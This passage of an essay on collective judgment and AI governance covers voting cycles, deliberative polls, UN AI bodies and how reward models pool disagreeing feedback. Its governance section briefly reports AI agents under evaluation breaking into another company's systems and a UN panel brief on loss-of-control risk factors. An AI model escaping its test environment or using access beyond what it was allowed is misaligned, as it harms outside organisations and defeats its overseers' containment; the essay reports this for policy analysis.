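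Researchers have since looked for cycles and found very few. Gerry Mackie, another political scientist, criticized several of the supposed real examples. In *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (1998), Regenwetter and Grofman reconstructed voters' possible preferences in seven elections and found cycles in only one. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* drew samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, and the samples also rarely contained cycles. The broadest evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), which examined 253 electoral polls in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

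This is strong evidence against Riker's pessimism about national elections, where people choose between parties or candidates, but much weaker evidence about connected judgments. In a large electorate with three options, a cycle can persist only if each of the three rankings that make up the cycle is more common than its exact reverse, and none of the three margins is as large as the other two combined. A contradiction between judgments needs only two moderate majorities that overlap too little.

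List shows the difference by imagining voters who do slightly better than chance. If they are slightly more likely to choose the best option than any other, the chance of a cycle disappears as the group grows. But if they are slightly more likely than not to judge each of two true premises correctly, and their opinions on the two are unrelated, a contradiction becomes certain as the group grows. So the same population could rank parties without a cycle and still contradict itself about AI.

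### What deliberation changes

List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls, covering thirteen issues, to test whether discussion makes preferences more orderly. In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the same questions again. Six of the polls concerned electricity in Texas. The others dealt with Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax revenue sharing in New Haven, Connecticut. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants.

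Proximity to single-peakedness, the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line, rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on the seven issues that had received the least public attention and by 0.12 on three that had received somewhat more. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. But it barely changed on average for the three most prominent issues (the airport, the monarchy and the Australian head of state).

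On nine of the thirteen issues, participants were more divided about the best option after deliberating than before. Learning seems to have mattered more than agreement. Where the researchers could measure knowledge, the score rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more by the end and by 0.05 among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the others.

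An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions caused much of the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax sharing. In both groups, most or all of the rise in the tax-sharing score came around the time they discussed that topic.

These results support the hope that people can sort out their disagreements by talking, but they don't show deliberation ending a cycle, because on all thirteen issues at least one option would have beaten or tied every other in a majority vote before anyone deliberated. Each poll also took place within a single country and measured preferences, not judgments on connected propositions.

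List and colleagues answer Riker that many important issues receive little attention, so deliberation could still help with them. That is fair, but a worldwide vote on stopping an AI model would attract a lot of attention, so it would probably resemble the monarchy more than Texas electricity. Most voters also could not spend a weekend learning about it.

### How people choose between procedures

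A group that contradicts itself needs a voting rule to settle the matter, and experiments suggest that people choose the rule partly based on the outcome. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, showed 1,092 people the votes of seven managers on whether an employee was suitable for a new job. In one version, the job required somebody young and trilingual. Four managers thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants chose whether the managers should vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

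Participants tended to find a single vote on the profile simpler, and those who did were more likely to favour it. The consequences for the employee also mattered. Separate votes would give her the job, and about half of the participants preferred them when everybody wanted the job, compared with 35% to 42% when nobody wanted it. Separate votes were also somewhat more popular when the two criteria rarely went together.

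Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, gave the same people two versions of a similar case. When four of seven experts thought an employee was competent, four thought he was motivated and two thought he was both, 61% of the 260 participants concluded that he was "competent and motivated". When the experts voted the same way on whether he was incompetent and unmotivated, only 45% concluded that he was both. A second experiment with 244 people replaced "and" with "or" and found a similar shift, from 57% to 44%.

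The effects on people's ratings of the procedures were small, the cases were hypothetical, and everyone saw the positive version first. Even so, the experiments are another reason to choose the procedure before the vote, since a global body might treat the same pattern of votes differently depending on whether the question was worded as "Is this model dangerous?" or "Is this model safe?"

Discussing the premises may still help people accept a decision they dislike. Bonnefon cites a 1991 experiment by Kameda in which participants who disagreed with the final judgment accepted it more if they had discussed each of its elements separately.

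### Deliberation through AI agents

AI could make deliberation possible on a much larger scale. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then deliberate on their behalf, while another AI system drafts the policy. In the main experiment, 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

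Most people preferred to take part themselves. But sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people. A simulated person had more influence on the budget if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also depended on which AI model the agent used. A formally equal discussion could therefore give more influence to people with better instructions or a better model.

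Satisfaction, fairness and closeness to people's preferred budgets measure approval and agreement. A group could do well on all of them and still hold contradictory judgments on connected propositions. The shares of a budget do add up to 100%, but only because the task requires it.

Easy agreement between agents may even be a bad sign. In 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the agents reached agreement at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that agents with different political positions drift towards the underlying model's leanings as they debate. If most people's agents ran on a few similar models, humanity's judgments could become consistent because the models gave similar answers, even if the people the agents represented disagreed.

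### The missing global data

No comparable test of consistency appears to exist for a deliberation across many countries, with or without AI. Ordinary opinion polls can't show whether majority views are consistent if they report the answer to each question separately. If 65% of the world accepted P and 55% accepted Q, anywhere from 20% to 55% could accept both. The majority views would contradict each other only if fewer than half accepted both.

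Researchers would need to ask each person in a representative sample of the world's population about every premise and the conclusion. They would also need to ask whether each person accepts the rule connecting these propositions. List's calculations assume that everybody accepts the rule and answers consistently, but real respondents might reject it or give inconsistent answers.

A truly random sample of 1,000 people would usually estimate the share who accept both premises to within about three percentage points, which is enough unless the share is close to one half. Making the sample random would be much harder than making it large enough, especially in countries where people are afraid to criticize their government's policy. Researchers would also need to repeat the survey after people had discussed the questions, because the opinions that matter are the ones people hold when they vote.

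## Which decisions about AI need a single consistent answer

A contradiction in global opinion matters only on questions that the world has to decide together, and many decisions about AI are not among them. A simple test of whether a decision has to be made together is what would happen if one country chose differently from all the others.

### If one country chooses differently

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* uses the example of a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities, parents and universities all want different things from it. If one country's chatbot included private universities and another's left them out, students elsewhere would lose nothing. Countries don't need a joint position on this question, so there is no joint position that could be contradictory. A ministry could still reach a contradictory position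 if its members voted on the reasons for its decision.

Other decisions need rules that are compatible but not necessarily identical. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, called for comparable safety assessments and common terminology without assuming that one model would suit every country. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes commitments among advanced economies to replace isolated national rules on child safety with ones that work together.

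When countries report AI incidents to each other, they may need to share only the facts and can each draw their own conclusions, which keeps their common agenda small. Suppose one country calls an incident serious only if an AI system escaped its test environment and harmed somebody, while another thinks either is enough. A common form that asks about the escape and the harm separately would serve both. If the form asked only whether the incident was serious, the countries would first have to agree on what "serious" meant, and their votes on connected questions might conflict.

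A limit on a dangerous kind of training needs to be the same in every country, because otherwise the most permissive country would in effect set the limit for all of them. If every country but one banned the training of models that can design new pathogens, companies could train them in the remaining country, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it anywhere.

| Decision | If one country differs | What countries need | Can the dilemma arise worldwide? |
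|---|---|---|---|
| Which universities a chatbot recommends | Other countries lose nothing | No common rule | No |
| How to report AI incidents | Other countries can't use its reports | Compatible rules | Only on the definitions they share |
| Whether to allow a dangerous kind of training | Every country faces the danger | One answer | Yes, if the decision needs shared reasons |

People disagree about whether some decisions about AI should be made internationally. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted developers to keep the most advanced models off outside networks at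 first. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

The breach supports the scientists' position, since one company's failure to maintain containment affected another company. But countries would only need to agree on a minimum standard, and any country could set a stricter one.

### When splitting the agenda works

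Humanity could avoid contradictions by giving different questions to different bodies, but only if the questions are logically and causally independent.

Questions are logically separate if every combination of answers to them is consistent. The three propositions in the invented world vote are not logically separate. A scientific body could find the model dangerous, a standards body could find its safeguards inadequate, and an assembly could vote to let training continue. These answers would still contradict one another, but the contradiction would be harder to notice because no single body would have given all three.

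Questions are causally separate if acting on one answer doesn't change the consequences of acting on the others. But suppose three neighbouring countries use the same AI system for air traffic control, and each is deciding whether to keep human controllers in reserve. Each country reasons that if the system fails, its flights can land next door, so it lets its controllers go. When the system fails in all three countries at once, the planes have nowhere to land.

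Each decision made sense, and each may have been unanimous. But all three plans relied on the claim that a neighbour would have human controllers, which cannot be true if none of the countries has any. The three decisions and that claim are inconsistent together, although any three of the four are compatible. Nobody noticed the contradiction because nobody had put the claim on an agenda.

In a hypothetical case with three countries, keeping controllers costs a country $30 million a year, and one country's controllers could handle emergency landings for all three. Without any controllers, each country expects to lose an average of $50 million a year. If the countries decide at the same time and each dismisses its controllers, relying on its neighbours, each saves $30 million but expects to lose $50 million. If they decide publicly and in turn, the first two can dismiss their controllers, knowing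 that the third will then do better to keep its own and pay the full $30 million. If they decide together, they can share one country's controllers and pay $10 million each. They would need to make only this decision jointly and could run the rest of their air traffic as they liked.

*AI of the People* assumes, for the time being, that each use of a general-purpose AI system needs its own independent authorization. This simplifies the mathematics and works for uses that don't affect one another. It would not account for the air traffic problem, where three authorizations are each reasonable but dangerous together. It also works poorly for skills with several uses. If people approved a model that finds software flaws for defenders but rejected one that finds them for attackers, a developer could hardly build the first without also building most of the second.

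### Where people could have a say in how AI is built

*AI of the People* mainly aims to identify the choices in AI development that people outside the company have a stake in. The first is whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose. Developers then choose the training data, decide how to label it, select a basic design, and set the objective that training rewards. Later they decide which values the system should follow, whether it is good enough to release, and which sources it may consult once in use.

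The paper matches many of these choices to voting problems that mathematicians already understand. Selecting a list of principles for a chatbot, for example, is like electing a committee, because together the principles should represent different groups. People could set a numerical limit, such as the highest acceptable error rate, by taking the median of everyone's proposals, which reduces the influence of extreme ones.

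Even here, deciding each question separately can go wrong. Suppose three groups disagree about the mix of a system's training data. The first wants 60% news, 30% books and 10% online forums. The second wants 30%, 10% and 60%, and the third wants 10%, 60% and 30%. The median for each type is 30%, so the mixture adds up to only 90%. For data, the paper recommends *portioning* methods, which are small-scale whole-agenda procedures that divide up the whole mixture at once.

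The paper's formal framework treats a finished AI system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and returns an output. For any fixed request, this function has the same mathematical form as a voting rule, with stakeholders as the voters and possible outputs as the candidates, so conditions on voting rules can also be applied to AI systems. Under the *participation* condition, nobody should get a worse output because they stated their preferences. Under the *majority criterion*, the system should not give one output if most people prefer another available output.

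No real system will meet such conditions every time, so the paper proposes counting how often a system violates them. One practical test is to compare a system's outputs with and without people's preferences as input. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, the system is using their input badly. Treating everyone equally is not enough, since a system can do that by ignoring everyone.

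With this framework, people could state precisely, and in principle measure, how far a system responds to them. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the necessary benchmarks to future work, so it does not show that any existing system is responsive. It also excludes the developer from the stakeholders, because the developer ultimately decides what the function will be. A company could therefore decide the important questions itself and still count everyone's preferences fairly on the questions it chose to ask.

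The framework would also miss the discursive dilemma, because it applies the majority criterion to one request at a time. Suppose the voters in the invented world vote were a system's stakeholders, and somebody asked the system in three separate conversations whether the model was dangerous, whether its safeguards were inadequate and whether training must stop. To meet the criterion each time, the system would have to answer yes, yes and no. It would get a perfect score for following the majority while contradicting itself. Researchers could catch this by also asking the system connected questions separately and counting the contradictions.

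The paper's idea of fairness over time has a similar problem. Under this idea, a group that makes up 20% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. This is attractive for separate decisions, such as which university the chatbot recommends each day, but taking turns can be worse than majority voting when the questions are connected. If the bloc that accepts only the danger decided the first question, the bloc that accepts only that the safeguards are inadequate decided the second, and either of them decided the third, the answers would again be yes, yes and no.

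### Who judges the evidence and who acts

The closest thing to a worldwide procedure for AI is a pair of UN bodies, one for assessing evidence and one for political discussion. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, and their current term runs until February 2029. The Panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects.

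The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and other groups discuss AI and hear the Panel's report. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, which gives them some power over the agenda, but only for a discussion.

Assessing the evidence is therefore separate from deciding how to act. The arrangement resembles a premise-based procedure without the final step of drawing a conclusion. The Panel can judge premises, such as whether current safeguards are adequate, but the resolution requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell states what to do. The resolution also attaches no consequences to the Panel's findings. Neither body reaches the conclusion, so their judgments can't create a contradiction between premises and conclusion.

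The separation helps protect the Panel's scientists from political pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists must be free of political influence for their assessments to be credible. The UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings. A panel that could stop a company from training a model would face much more pressure to find the model harmless or dangerous, depending on who was applying the pressure.

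The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also protects its credibility by including only findings with broad scientific consensus, as its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This works like a supermajority threshold and has the same drawback of leaving important questions open. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), the Panel itself warns that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

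The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, in September 2026. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either. Leaving the question open in this way is sensible, but companies can keep training models in the meantime.

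The Dialogue has found agreement mostly on general points. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs published a summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two of the summary's four areas of agreement: that AI holds great promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries benefit. Hardly anyone would object to these points, but agreeing on them would not settle a decision such as whether to stop a training run.

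People disagreed as soon as they had to set priorities. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The analysis also suggests that access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. If so, the Dialogue may make the most progress on matters where a few willing countries could act without the rest.

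The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the Dialogue's main strength, its inclusion of every country, which gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then reconsider the future of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to them.

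Neither body can bind anyone, and the United States has made clear that it wouldn't accept such a power. The Inquirer quotes a US representative's response to the Panel: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". According to the Panel's July report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has another 15%. So although every state has an equal seat at the Dialogue, a limit on training would depend overwhelmingly on those two countries.

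Both bodies are also restricted to non-military AI, which splits the agenda even though civilian and military AI are causally connected. A model that can break into a company's computers can probably break into an army's too, and a worldwide limit on training would achieve little if it exempted military laboratories.

If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, as Chin and colleagues define it, the UN bodies can help set the goals but can do little to achieve them. At a summit in November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a means of enforcement that needs no world authority. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the principles in the Paris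 Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept them to sell in the signatories' markets. This could influence companies that want foreign customers, but it would do little to restrain a state building AI for its own use.

### When an AI system combines people's opinions

Companies, as well as official bodies, can combine opinions about AI. They already train chatbots on the judgments of many people, so they need some way to handle disagreements during training.

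In one common method, people say which of two answers they prefer. The company trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The method assumes that one true set of scores underlies everyone's choices and treats disagreement as noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that when people genuinely disagree, this combines their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They propose that developers use voting theory to deliberately choose a method for combining preferences, and they mention the inconsistent judgments that List and Pettit studied as one of the dangers.

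Their illustration has 23 people ranking three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). Three respectable voting rules each choose a different winner. C wins under the Borda count, which gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. A wins under instant run-off voting, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority.

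A reward model can't represent this cycle, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A all at once. The company's choice of comparisons may therefore decide the result. In the standard statistical model, the bigger the difference between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. If everyone compares all three pairs, C gets the highest score because it wins 25 comparisons, against 24 for B and 20 for A. But if the company doesn't ask anyone to compare C with A, the remaining comparisons put A above B and B above C, so A comes first. If it leaves out the comparison between A and B instead, B comes first.

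So the company could get any answer it wanted without changing or inventing votes. It could also skew the result by accident, since nobody can ask people to compare every pair of possible answers. Real training data covers far more answers than this example, so the bias would be much harder to spot.

The problem remains under another method, *constitutional AI*, in which developers give an AI system a list of principles for judging and revising its own answers. Conitzer and colleagues explain that during training, the system repeatedly revises its answers to fit a principle picked from the list. A separate model then compares pairs of answers using some of the principles. If honesty and kindness conflict, the result depends partly on which principles are picked and how the model weighs them. Even if the public voted on every principle, it could still have no say in how such conflicts are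 resolved.

A system can sometimes avoid choosing a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could list several answers to a controversial question, or vary its answers to reflect the range of opinion. This works when people can act on different answers. It would be useless in a system that had to decide whether to stop a training run, because the run must either stop or continue.

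Using several AI models does not solve the problem either. If three models gave the same answers as the three judges, and a majority vote decided each question, the result would contain the same contradiction. Another model that combined their answers into one consistent report would have to drop one of the majority findings. Readers might never learn of the conflict, whereas a court that publishes its judges' votes leaves it on record.

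Companies could make this power easier to check by publishing the pooling method and the list of comparisons before training begins. They would also need to keep the individual judgments so that independent researchers could combine them in other ways. The final scores are not enough because researchers cannot tell from them whether the judgments agreed or formed a cycle.
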